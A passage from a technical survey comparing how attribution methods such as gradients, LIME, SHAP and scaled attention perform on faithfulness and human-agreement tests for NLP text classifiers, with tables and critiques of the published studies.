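It is unclear why signed scores do so badly. With the CNN on tweets, Shapley value sampling has a human agreement of 0.789, far above the 0.573 of random scores. Yet masking its top words gives an area of 64.72, which is worse than the 56.45 for random masking. Uninformative scores would land close to the random figure, not well above it. A reversed sign or a mix-up of labels in the masking test could produce such a result, but something about the classifiers could also be responsible. The comparison with random is also rough, because the paper gives one random figure per dataset for all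 three networks.

### Why the two studies disagree about gradients and LIME

The studies measure faithfulness differently, but that can't explain the whole conflict, because they also differ on how well the methods match human marks, a measure that involves no deletion. In ERASER, LIME matches the human marks on e-SNLI better than the gradient does (0.513 against 0.416), while Atanasova and colleagues found the opposite with BERT (0.465 for LIME against 0.615 for the plain gradient with the L2 norm). On film reviews, both studies put the gradient ahead. So at least on e-SNLI, the token scores themselves must have differed in quality between the studies.

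The reduction is the best-supported cause of the disagreement. With BERT, changing only the reduction for input times gradient, from the L2 norm to the mean, moves the method from ahead of LIME to behind it on faithfulness in all three datasets. DeYoung and colleagues do not state how they reduced their gradients. If they kept the signs, the two studies would largely agree about BERT. On e-SNLI, their gradient method's human agreement is 0.059 above random. In the other study, the mean version has the same margin, while the L2 version's margin is 0.327. This is only a hint that they kept the signs, because the studies used different networks and agreement measures. Later tests with planted shortcuts measure the effect of the reduction more directly.

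The network probably also affects the ranking. The mean version of input times gradient does worse than LIME in all three BERT rows, but better in five of the six rows for the CNN and the LSTM. Atanasova and colleagues did not test ERASER's network, a mostly frozen BERT with an LSTM on top, so their results cannot show how gradients behave in it.

LIME may also have done worse in the second study because it used too few samples. Neither paper states how many it used, but the computation that Atanasova and colleagues report allows a rough estimate. Dividing occlusion's computation by its number of forward passes gives the computation per pass. By that measure, LIME used the equivalent of about 11 passes for an e-SNLI pair with BERT, about 1,000 for a tweet with BERT and about 23 for a tweet with the CNN. Eleven samples are far too few to fit separate weights for 27 tokens. On tweets, LIME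 trails the best gradient scores by 5 points with BERT and by 30 with the CNN, as one would expect if the number of samples mattered. However, the counter may have recorded batches of samples rather than single ones. The number of samples can't be the full explanation either, because occlusion does no sampling and does almost as badly on tweets with the CNN.

The remaining differences are in how the studies test the methods. ERASER's deletion scores use the probability of the predicted label, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 counts as 0.40. If the classifier still predicts the same label at 0.55, that fall has no effect on a test based on F1. LIME fits its linear model to the classifier's probabilities, which should help it more in ERASER than in an F1-based test.

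Using correct labels can even reverse the result for a single text. Suppose a model classifies a negative review as positive because of the word "superb". Removing "superb" lowers the probability of "positive", so a method that identifies the word scores better on ERASER. In the other test, the same removal may correct the mistake and raise the model's F1, which counts against the method. Such cases can't decide the result for BERT on e-SNLI, where the model is right about nine times in ten, but they could affect the result for the CNN on tweets, where F1 is 0.730.

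The two tests also focus on different parts of the ranking. Three of ERASER's five cuts cover a tenth of the text or less, whereas half of Atanasova and colleagues' masking curve lies beyond ERASER's last cut. A method that finds the few most important words but orders the rest badly would do better in ERASER than in the other test.

Finally, ERASER deletes tokens, which shortens the text, whereas Atanasova and colleagues replace them with mask tokens, which keeps the length the same. LIME's own samples leave words out, so ERASER's test is again closer to how LIME works. It is hard to tell how much this matters because neither study ran both versions on the same model. A method can also resemble the test and still do poorly. Occlusion replaces words, as Atanasova and colleagues' test does, but its faithfulness with BERT on e-SNLI was 55.24, almost the same as the 56.05 for random scores.

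## Deletion tests on fine-tuned transformers

The two benchmarks from 2020 ranked gradients and LIME in opposite orders, partly because they tested different networks. Later researchers mostly ran deletion tests on transformers such as BERT, fine-tuned (trained further) for the task, but the best-performing method still varies from study to study. Attention scaled by its gradient performed best by wide margins on six datasets, but nobody has yet compared it with all the main alternatives on the same classifier.

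### Attention scaled by its gradient

In 2019, Serrano and Smith proposed a way to give attention weights a sign and make them specific to a label. Their method multiplies each weight $\alpha_i$ by the derivative of the model's output $\hat{y}$ for the predicted label with respect to that weight:

$$s_i=\alpha_i\,\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial \alpha_i}$$

A token now scores highly only if the model attends to it and more attention to it would raise the output.

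In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) compared scaled attention with plain attention, input times gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and random scores. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input (here all zeros) and credits the difference to the input tokens. They fine-tuned BERT-base separately on six sets of reviews: SST (single sentences from film reviews, averaging 17 tokens), IMDB (whole film reviews, 247 tokens), Yelp (restaurant reviews, 153), and Amazon reviews of digital music (38), pantry goods (24) and musical instruments (65).

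They normalised the deletion scores to allow for how much the model can lose in the first place. Let $D_0$ be the drop in the predicted label's probability when zeros replace the whole text. With $m(x)_c$ for the probability of label $c$ and $r$ for the rationale, as before, their formulas come to

$$\text{NormComp}=\frac{\max(0,\;m(x)_c-m(x\setminus r)_c)}{D_0},\qquad \text{NormSuff}=1-\frac{\max(0,\;m(x)_c-m(r)_c)}{D_0}$$

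Suppose the model gives a label a probability of 0.95 for the full text and 0.55 for the blank one, so $D_0$ is 0.40. If removing the rationale lowers the probability to 0.65, the normalised comprehensiveness is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. If the probability is 0.85 for the rationale alone, the normalised sufficiency is also 0.75. Higher is now better on both measures. The formulas are undefined when the label is just as probable for the blank text as for the full one, because $D_0$ is then zero.

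The table shows each model's results on test texts from its own dataset, averaged over rationales of 2, 10, 20 and 50% of the tokens.

| Measure | Dataset | Scaled attention | Attention | DeepLIFT | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | SST | **0.39** | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| | IMDB | **0.48** | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
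| | Yelp | **0.20** | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| | Digital music | **0.32** | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| | Pantry | **0.42** | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| | Instruments | **0.52** | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Sufficiency | SST | **0.51** | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| | IMDB | **0.55** | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| | Yelp | **0.32** | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
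| | Digital music | **0.56** | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| | Pantry | **0.46** | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| | Instruments | **0.34** | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Scaled attention ranks first in every row. Its comprehensiveness exceeds the random baseline by 0.08 on Yelp and by 0.19 to 0.32 elsewhere. Integrated gradients never beat random scores by more than 0.08 on either measure, and DeepLIFT scores below random on digital music and pantry goods. Input times gradient also stays close to random, although its L2 version was among the most faithful methods in the 2020 tests by Atanasova and colleagues. The reduction may again explain the difference, since Chrysostomou and Aletras define the method only as the input multiplied by its gradient.

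Some results at individual lengths are weak, which can't be seen from the averages. Each cell in the next table gives the scores at 2, 10 and 20% of the tokens, and the arrow points from the training dataset to the test dataset.

| Measure | Training → test | Scaled attention | Attention | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | SST → SST | 0.29 / 0.42 / 0.54 | 0.00 / 0.20 / 0.34 | 0.11 / 0.22 / 0.33 | 0.19 / 0.25 / 0.34 | 0.11 / 0.16 / 0.22 |
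| | SST → IMDB | 0.39 / 0.69 / 0.80 | 0.14 / 0.39 / 0.54 | 0.13 / 0.24 / 0.36 | 0.18 / 0.26 / 0.36 | 0.11 / 0.19 / 0.29 |
| | Yelp → Yelp | 0.06 / 0.15 / 0.25 | 0.01 / 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.02 / 0.06 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.08 / 0.15 | 0.02 / 0.05 / 0.09 |
| | Yelp → SST | 0.09 / 0.23 / 0.35 | 0.00 / 0.15 / 0.27 | 0.09 / 0.16 / 0.26 | 0.12 / 0.20 / 0.29 | 0.08 / 0.13 / 0.20 |
| Sufficiency | SST → SST | 0.46 / 0.55 / 0.68 | 0.40 / 0.43 / 0.51 | 0.42 / 0.46 / 0.51 | 0.43 / 0.45 / 0.49 | 0.42 / 0.43 / 0.45 |
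| | SST → IMDB | 0.40 / 0.65 / 0.77 | 0.33 / 0.44 / 0.55 | 0.35 / 0.37 / 0.39 | 0.35 / 0.36 / 0.38 | 0.35 / 0.36 / 0.38 |
| | Yelp → Yelp | 0.13 / 0.22 / 0.43 | 0.13 / 0.23 / 0.41 | 0.13 / 0.26 / 0.40 | 0.13 / 0.20 / 0.30 | 0.12 / 0.17 / 0.25 |
| | Yelp → SST | 0.46 / 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.46 / 0.47 / 0.51 | 0.48 / 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.47 / 0.46 / 0.48 | 0.47 / 0.48 / 0.49 |

Scaled attention is outperformed only with the model trained on Yelp. On Yelp texts, DeepLIFT has better sufficiency at 10%, and on SST sentences, scaled attention's sufficiency at 2% is slightly worse than random. Two percent of a 17-token sentence is about a third of a token, so the 2% test probably depends on a single word.

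These figures also show that the published averages are not plain means of the scores at the four lengths. For SST, scaled attention has sufficiency scores of 0.46, 0.55 and 0.68 at the first three lengths and a published average of 0.51. If that average were a plain mean, the 50% score would be 0.35, far below the 20% score. Dividing the sum by five, as ERASER's formula does for four lengths, gives a more believable 50% score of 0.86. The order of the methods is the same either way.

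Chrysostomou and Aletras also trained new BERT classifiers on only the extracted words. For pantry reviews, a classifier trained on the top 20% of tokens reached a macro F1 of 67.3 with scaled attention, 67.2 with DeepLIFT and 48.6 with input times gradient, compared with 70.2 for the full text. Yet DeepLIFT's sufficiency at that length was 0.19, worse than the 0.27 of random tokens. The words DeepLIFT selected carried the label, but the original model could not use them because it had not been trained on such fragments. A method's deletion scores correlated significantly with the new classifier's F1 in only four of the 18 pairings of training and test data.

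### Why scores can rise on unfamiliar texts

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested each model on the other two datasets in its group of three. They expected explanations to become less faithful there, but the deletion scores often rose. With the model trained on Yelp, DeepLIFT's comprehensiveness was 0.16 on Yelp, 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDB. Chrysostomou and Aletras call these increases misleading because random scores often rise too. The random baseline's comprehensiveness was higher out of domain in 10 of the 12 pairings, although its sufficiency was higher in only four.

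Longer texts could explain some of this, because 20% of an IMDB review is about 49 tokens and 20% of an SST sentence is three or four. Regrouping their results by test dataset keeps the texts the same and changes only the model. The cells give the comprehensiveness of scaled attention, with the random baseline in parentheses.

| Test texts | Model trained on the same dataset | Models trained on the other two datasets |
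|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.39 (0.19) | IMDB 0.46 (0.27), Yelp 0.24 (0.17) |
| IMDB | 0.48 (0.16) | SST 0.54 (0.23), Yelp 0.34 (0.19) |
| Yelp | 0.20 (0.12) | SST 0.48 (0.21), IMDB 0.45 (0.21) |
| Digital music | 0.32 (0.13) | Pantry 0.41 (0.19), instruments 0.46 (0.23) |
| Pantry | 0.42 (0.20) | Digital music 0.46 (0.21), instruments 0.51 (0.27) |
| Instruments | 0.52 (0.26) | Digital music 0.47 (0.19), pantry 0.52 (0.24) |

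In 9 of the 12 comparisons, removing random words harms predictions more for the model trained on other data. Text length can't explain this difference. A more likely cause is that models assign their labels with less confidence on unfamiliar texts, and less confident predictions are easier to change.

A two-label classifier shows how large this effect can be. It converts its score to a probability using an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0 and 1 and steep in the middle. Suppose that removing a certain word always lowers the score by 1. If the score starts at 4, the probability falls from 0.982 to 0.953, a drop of 0.03. If it starts at 2, the probability falls from 0.881 to 0.731, a drop of 0.15. Normalising widens the gap. If a blank text gets a probability of 0.5, $D_0$ is 0.48 for the starting score of 4 and 0.38 for the starting score of 2, so the normalised drops are 0.06 and 0.39.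 The word has the same effect on the score in both cases, and the attribution method has found it in both.

Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting a method out of domain only if it beats random scores, and treating a larger margin as a sign of greater faithfulness. The first recommendation is sound, but the second is less safe, because the margin between good and random rationales also grows when deletions change a model's predictions more easily. For the SST model, scaled attention's margin over random was 0.20 on SST and 0.31 on IMDB, and in half of the 12 pairings the margin was larger out of domain. The method is unlikely to have become more faithful on texts the model had never learned to handle.

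### DecompX and ALTI

That comparison omitted methods that trace contributions through the whole network. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) tested two of them, DecompX and ALTI, on SST sentences with BigBird-RoBERTa, a transformer built for long inputs. ALTI estimates how much each position contributes to the output of each layer's attention block, then combines these contributions across layers. Unlike DecompX, it leaves out the feed-forward networks between the attention blocks. The paper also tested top-layer attention, attention rollout (which combines the attention weights of all layers) and input times gradient.

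DecompX and ALTI had the best normalised comprehensiveness and sufficiency across rationales of 1 to 100% of the tokens. DecompX did well both with and without the classification head. The version with the head gives signed scores, so signed scores can do well in deletion tests, although they did badly in those of Atanasova and colleagues.

The result does not show whether DecompX is better than scaled attention. Ferreira and colleagues did not test scaled attention, LIME or any Shapley method, and Chrysostomou and Aletras did not test DecompX or ALTI. Both studies tested input times gradient, but it did worse than DecompX in one and worse than scaled attention in the other, so it cannot be used to rank the two. DecompX and ALTI also took too long or ran out of memory on film reviews averaging 786 tokens, even when an Nvidia A100 processed only two texts at a time. Their lead therefore comes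 from tests on sentences of about 25 tokens.

### Model size and the problem of neutral pairs

In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) applied LIME to four sizes of DeBERTaV3, a transformer in the BERT family, ranging from 22 to 304 million parameters. Two of the three datasets, MNLI and e-SNLI, contain sentence pairs whose second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The third, CoS-E, contains commonsense questions, and the models were not trained on it. Each comprehensiveness score in the table comes from 100 texts and combines the drops for rationales of 10, 30 and 50% of the tokens.

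| Dataset | Extra small | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.796 | **0.823** |
| e-SNLI | 0.726 | 0.724 | 0.764 | **0.778** |
| CoS-E | 0.304 | 0.316 | 0.356 | **0.391** |

The largest model has the highest score on every dataset, and Heyen and colleagues take this as a sign that LIME is more faithful to larger models. Only the CoS-E result is strong, where the gap between the smallest and largest models is about three times its standard error, assuming the two samples are independent. The ratio is about 1.6 on e-SNLI and about 1.1 on MNLI.

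Even on CoS-E, the increase may occur because larger models assign higher probabilities to their answers, leaving more probability to lose, and not because their explanations are better. A random baseline for each model size would have helped distinguish these possibilities, but the study has none. Overlap with human-marked words barely changed with model size, staying between 0.230 and 0.235 on CoS-E.

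The sentence pairs also exposed a problem with comprehensiveness. Neutral pairs generally scored lower than contradictions. For example, the premise "A man is playing a guitar" and the hypothesis "The man is famous" form a neutral pair. Without the key word "famous", the hypothesis still neither follows from the premise nor contradicts it, so the model's label need not change. If the hypothesis is "The man is asleep", removing "asleep" removes the contradiction. A perfect list of important words would therefore score badly on the first pair and well on the second. Heyen and colleagues conclude that comprehensiveness suits some tasks better than others. Part of the difference between datasets in any deletion test may come from the labels of their texts.

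### Changing how the model is trained

Training can also change the ranking, even when the texts and the type of network stay the same. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison of scaled attention and the four other methods after training the classifier differently. Their training penalises large gradients and sudden changes in the output when the embeddings shift slightly, and it pulls the model's attention weights towards its integrated-gradients scores.

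On SST, DeepLIFT's sufficiency rose from 0.42 to 0.71, passing scaled attention at 0.68. Scaled attention still led on comprehensiveness, 0.56 to 0.52. The random baseline's sufficiency fell from 0.38 to 0.30, so the new model did not simply tolerate missing words better. The size of the gains is less certain, because Li and colleagues' scores for ordinary training on SST match those of Chrysostomou and Aletras to two decimal places, even though the two teams describe averaging over different rationale lengths.

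*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tests the effect of training more cleanly. The study fine-tuned LegalBERT, a BERT model pretrained on legal text, to predict from court documents which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case involves. It was then trained again with a penalty that pushes apart the model's internal vectors for words of opposite meaning, to try to reduce stereotypes. Both versions used the same data and the same five random seeds. The table shows sufficiency as the absolute change in probability when mask tokens replace everything outside the rationale, so lower is better.

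| Tokens kept | KernelSHAP, ordinary training | KernelSHAP, with penalty | Integrated gradients, ordinary training | Integrated gradients, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.129 | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.168 |
| 5% | 0.128 | 0.170 | 0.126 | 0.195 |
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.180 | 0.124 | 0.257 |

With ordinary training, the two methods were practically tied, since the scores vary by about 0.01 between seeds. The penalty made sufficiency worse for both methods at every length, while the classifier's macro F1 fell only from 0.670 to 0.656. Replacing the opposites with random word pairs had much the same effect, so the meaning of the pairs was not the cause.

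The test also seems to have barely distinguished good rationales from bad ones. Under ordinary training, keeping 51 of 512 tokens was scarcely better than keeping five. With the penalty, keeping more of the supposedly important words moved the model's output further from the original. El Kacemi and colleagues acknowledge that texts made up mostly of mask tokens are out of distribution and may give unreliable probabilities. KernelSHAP also used only 128 sampled subsets, which are too few to estimate separate effects for 512 tokens.

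### Toolkits and wider frameworks

Software now lets developers run such comparisons on their own classifiers. ferret offers five attribution methods and six measures. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) is a toolkit that offers eight methods and replaces the usual deletion scores with "soft" versions. Soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency randomly blank out parts of each token's embedding, with probabilities that depend on the token's attribution score, so no word has to be removed completely. The toolkit also includes FAD and AUC-TP, which drop or mask the top tokens and track the classifier's performance.

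Dhaini and colleagues tried all eight methods on film reviews with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer. SHAP-I in the table is a version of SHAP that accounts for interactions between words.

| Method | Soft comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Soft sufficiency (lower is better) | FAD (lower is better) | AUC-TP (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | **0.251** | **0.001** | 0.956 | 0.501 |
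| Input × gradient | 0.119 | 0.014 | 0.939 | 0.497 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.096 | 0.013 | 0.905 | 0.503 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.116 | 0.009 | 0.891 | 0.508 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.095 | 0.018 | **0.882** | 0.510 |
| LIME | 0.089 | 0.002 | 0.920 | **0.488** |
| SHAP | 0.118 | 0.047 | 0.947 | 0.515 |
| SHAP-I | 0.185 | 0.091 | 0.937 | 0.491 |

In the paper's table, the plain gradient is best on both soft measures, while DeepLIFT is seventh of eight on soft comprehensiveness and sixth on soft sufficiency. DeepLIFT leads only on FAD, where the plain gradient comes last. These results do not support the paper's claim that DeepLIFT is the most faithful method overall, particularly on the soft measures. Three different methods lead across the table's four columns, and without a random baseline it is hard to say which differences matter.

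The plain gradient may have the highest soft comprehensiveness partly because it spreads its scores so evenly. A soft measure depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, so a method that gives many tokens moderate scores disturbs more of the text. The plain gradient and SHAP-I spread their scores most evenly by the toolkit's sparseness measure, and they have the two highest soft comprehensiveness values.

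Other frameworks leave out deletion. *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues, 2025) compared LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and attention on film reviews and tweets. The five models ranged from TinyBERT, with 14.5 million parameters, to a far larger version of DeBERTa. LIME had the best combined score in nine of the ten pairings of model and dataset, and SHAP in the tenth.

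That score is the average of four properties: agreement with human annotators, stability under small input changes, consistency between retrained models, and difference between the explanations for two labels. None of them tests whether the model's prediction depended on the highlighted words. The consistency measure also favours attention, because it compares distances between explanations with distances between attention weights. Attention is compared with itself, so it scores 0.9999 for every model. LIME's lead is therefore a reason to expect stable explanations that people agree with, but it is little evidence that they are faithful.

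### Model, dataset, text length and domain

Heyen and colleagues varied only model size. They tested only LIME, so their results show how size affects the score but not whether it changes the ranking of methods. El Kacemi and colleagues varied only the training in their legal study. Adding a penalty separated two methods that had been tied, with sufficiency of 0.180 for KernelSHAP and 0.257 for integrated gradients at 10%. The integrated-gradients figure varied by 0.081 between seeds, so this change in the ranking is uncertain. Mersha and colleagues changed the model and kept the datasets fixed, but they did not run a deletion test.

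**Dataset.** In Chrysostomou and Aletras's comparison across datasets, the texts, the labels and the trained model all changed together. Scaled attention had a comprehensiveness of only 0.20 on Yelp, and this seems to be largely due to the trained model rather than the reviews. Models trained on SST and IMDB scored 0.48 and 0.45 on the same reviews, and the Yelp model had the lowest score of the three on every test set in its group. The Yelp model was trained on 476,000 reviews, compared with 6,920 sentences for the SST model.

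**Text length.** Chrysostomou and Aletras tested each model on two unfamiliar datasets. For four of the six models, scaled attention had higher comprehensiveness on the dataset with longer texts. This is weak evidence that text length has an effect, because none of these studies shortened the same texts while keeping the model fixed. Chrysostomou and Aletras did vary the length of the rationale on its own, and this can change which method scores best. On Yelp, DeepLIFT has the best sufficiency at 10% of the tokens and scaled attention has the best at 20%.

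The out-of-domain tests ran the same model on different texts, so the texts differed in length and subject as well as domain. Regrouping the results by test set compares different models on the same texts. Scaled attention has the best average on both measures in all 18 pairings of model and test set, but the ranking of the other methods is less stable. With the model trained on reviews of musical instruments, DeepLIFT ties for second place on comprehensiveness on reviews from that domain, at 0.29 against 0.26 for random scores. On pantry reviews it falls to 0.25, below the random baseline of 0.27.

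## Which methods match the words that people mark

Tests of human agreement require people to mark the evidence in each text, but they don't require shortened texts. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured human agreement alongside a new test of faithfulness and concluded that different methods score best on each. The difference looks smaller in their results than this conclusion implies.

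### A faithfulness test built on translations

The new test uses Jacovi and Goldberg's principle that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. Translating a text produces a similar input without deleting words. Zaman and Belinkov fine-tuned two multilingual transformers, mBERT and XLM-R, on MNLI's English sentence pairs, with three seeds each. They then ran the classifiers on XNLI, which has the same kind of sentence pairs in English and 14 other languages.

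For each pair, they computed attribution scores for the English version and for a translation. An alignment program worked out which words correspond, and each English word then received the sum of the scores of its foreign counterparts. For example, German renders "8pm" as "20 Uhr". If "20" scores 0.3 and "Uhr" scores 0.1, the aligned score of "8pm" is 0.4. The last step is to compare the English words' own scores, $\omega_{\text{en}}$, with the aligned scores, $\bar\omega_c$, using Spearman's rank correlation, and to average over $M$ sentence pairs and four languages $c$ (Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French):

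$$\bar\rho=\frac{1}{4M}\sum_{c}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\rho\left(\omega^{(i)}_{\text{en}},\,\bar\omega^{(i)}_{c}\right)$$

A separate experiment measured human agreement by using mean average precision to compare attribution scores for English BERT classifiers with the words people marked in e-SNLI. The table gives both results for scores computed from the top label's output. "Embedding only" uses the size of each word's input vector and ignores the prediction.

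| Method | Reduction | Alignment test | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | L2 | **0.720** | 0.651 |
| | mean | 0.059 | 0.395 |
| Plain gradient | L2 | 0.566 | **0.653** |
| | mean | 0.568 | **0.653** |
| Guided backpropagation | L2 | 0.566 | **0.653** |
| | mean | 0.003 | 0.413 |
| Integrated gradients | L2 | 0.610 | 0.633 |
| | mean | 0.188 | 0.473 |
| Embedding only | L2 | 0.697 | 0.437 |
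| | mean | 0.555 | 0.230 |
| Shapley value sampling | none | 0.228 | 0.522 |
| Occlusion | none | 0.148 | 0.547 |
| LIME | none | 0.042 | 0.407 |

Input times gradient with the L2 norm scores highest on the alignment test. The plain gradient, with either reduction, ties with the L2 version of guided backpropagation for the highest human agreement. Zaman and Belinkov also computed every score from the loss, the model's error on the correct label. The same methods led, at 0.721 and 0.655, but this setting has little practical use because a deployed classifier does not have the correct label.

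Different methods score best on faithfulness and on human agreement, but input times gradient with the L2 norm, the best on faithfulness, is only 0.002 behind on human agreement, so it can be used for both purposes with almost no loss. The two criteria conflict more clearly lower in the table, where occlusion matches the words people mark far better than the embedding-only scores do (0.547 against 0.437) but does far worse on the alignment test (0.148 against 0.697).

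The embedding-only row is also a reason to doubt the alignment test. Its scores ignore the prediction, so they cannot explain it faithfully, yet they rank second. Methods score higher on this test when their scores are consistent between translations, and a fixed property of each word, such as the size of its vector, can be very consistent. Input times gradient multiplies the gradient by that same vector, which may be why it beats the plain gradient by 0.15 on this test but not on human agreement.

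The test also assumes that the classifier gives both versions the same label. mBERT's accuracy was 81.5% in English and 69.5% in Bulgarian, so at least 12% of the Bulgarian pairs received a different label from their English originals. A faithful method could rightly explain those pairs differently, but the formula penalizes it for doing so.

LIME's score of 0.042 probably reflects its settings as much as the method itself. Zaman and Belinkov used the software's default of 50 samples per text, and noise from so few samples would differ between the English text and its translation. The choice of classifier also mattered. With mBERT, the plain gradient scored higher than integrated gradients (0.628 to 0.591, both with the L2 norm), but with XLM-R it scored lower (0.505 to 0.628).

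The plain gradient does about equally well with both reductions because Zaman and Belinkov's version takes absolute values before averaging. The version that Atanasova and colleagues used in 2020 probably did the same.

Zaman and Belinkov also published highlights for XNLI in all 15 languages, but they generated these automatically instead of collecting human marks. They applied the plain gradient to mBERT on the English texts, kept the words above a cut-off and copied the highlights to the other languages through the word alignments. They and a colleague then corrected 30 pairs in each of four languages. The F1 between the automatic and corrected highlights ranged from 0.68 in Arabic to 0.85 in Russian. Ranking attribution methods on this data would favour the plain gradient, which scores a perfect 1.0 on the English part because it produced those highlights.

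### Attention and LIME on hate speech

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) provides human marks for a harder task. Three crowd workers labelled each of its 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab as hateful, offensive or normal, and annotators highlighted the words that justified a hateful or offensive label. The researchers compared attention with LIME on four classifiers, taking the top five tokens as the rationale because people had marked about 5.5 on average. Two of the classifiers had extra training that pushed their attention weights towards the human marks. "BiRNN" is a network that reads the text in both directions.

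| Classifier | Method | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN | Attention | 0.369 | 0.643 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| | LIME | 0.386 | 0.650 | 0.308 | -0.075 |
| BiRNN, trained on marks | Attention | 0.506 | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| | LIME | 0.407 | 0.685 | 0.343 | -0.075 |
| BERT | Attention | 0.497 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
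| | LIME | 0.468 | 0.747 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT, trained on marks | Attention | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| | LIME | 0.452 | 0.722 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

Whether attention or LIME better matches the words people mark depends on the classifier. Attention matches them better with ordinary BERT, LIME does with the BERT trained on the marks, and the two are nearly tied with the ordinary BiRNN. LIME is more faithful than attention by sufficiency on all four classifiers and by comprehensiveness on three.

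Mathew and colleagues give no random baseline, but it is easy to estimate one for token F1. If people marked $m$ of a text's $n$ tokens and a method picks $k$ at random, the expected overlap is $km/n$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[F_1]=\frac{2km}{n(k+m)}$$

Posts average about 23 tokens, so random picks would score roughly 0.22. Both methods clear that easily.

The BiRNN results show that attention weights can match human marks more closely without the prediction depending much more on the marked words. Training on the marks raised attention's AUPRC from 0.643 to 0.841, but its comprehensiveness hardly changed and its sufficiency got worse. LIME's AUPRC on the same two classifiers rose by only 0.035.

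*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) later compared other methods on the same dataset. Integrated gradients matched the marks better than SHAP on each of three classifiers, with an AUPRC of 0.52 against 0.43 for BERT, 0.56 against 0.48 for RoBERTa, and 0.59 against 0.52 for a RoBERTa trained partly on the marks. Agreement also depended on whom a post was about. With BERT and integrated gradients, it ranged from 0.47 for posts about refugees to 0.58 for posts about women, a larger difference than the one between the two methods.

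These AUPRC values are far below those of Mathew and colleagues, who got 0.747 for LIME with BERT. The two studies probably prepared the marks or calculated the area differently, so only comparisons within each study are reliable.

### Whose marks count

People may also disagree systematically about the evidence. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) recruited 744 annotators in six equal groups, with Black, Latino and white annotators each split into people under 36 and people over 37. The annotators labelled texts from SST-2 (film reviews), DynaSent (customer reviews) and CoS-E, and marked the words that supported their labels. The researchers fine-tuned 16 transformers and extracted rationales by attention rollout and layer-wise relevance propagation. They compared rationales only on the 152 to 209 texts per dataset for which all six groups had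 chosen the same label.

On the two sentiment datasets, the models' rationales matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, except among white annotators on SST-2, where they matched younger ones better. Averaged over the 16 models, token F1 was 0.29, and the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054. Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that models are biased towards older and white annotators, and suggest that the age of the people who wrote the training texts is part of the cause.

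The length of the rationales offers a simpler explanation. Jakobsen and colleagues set $k$ separately for each group, to match the share of words that the group marked. When $k$ equals $m$, the formula for random picks reduces to $m/n$, so a group that marks 35% of the words gets an F1 of about 0.35 by chance and a group that marks 29% gets 0.29. The groups did differ in this respect (all figures are percentages of words marked):

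| Dataset | Black, older | Black, younger | Latino, older | Latino, younger | White, older | White, younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | 33.7 | 32.5 | 31.5 | 29.8 | 34.7 | 29.1 |
| SST-2 | 32.1 | 25.1 | 30.7 | 27.8 | 29.1 | 32.7 |
| CoS-E | 31.9 | 32.9 | 34.1 | 32.2 | 33.3 | 33.6 |

On the sentiment data, older annotators marked more words than younger ones in every pairing except white annotators on SST-2, which is also the exception in the models' agreement. On CoS-E, where the share of words marked hardly varies, Jakobsen and colleagues found no large group differences. On DynaSent, the share ranges from 29.1% to 34.7%, which would by itself produce a gap of 0.056.

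This is an inference from the published averages, and it does not prove that the groups value the same words. But the models' average F1 of 0.29 is about what random picks would score, which suggests that the models match any group's marks little better than chance. This also makes it hard to interpret another of the study's findings, that agreement mostly fell as models got larger and more accurate.

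### What users prefer

Overlap with marked words is an indirect measure of how readers respond to an explanation, and some researchers ask readers directly. In *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) showed film reviews to 42 people recruited online. The classifier was a support vector machine that uses only which words occur, so the results may not apply to transformers.

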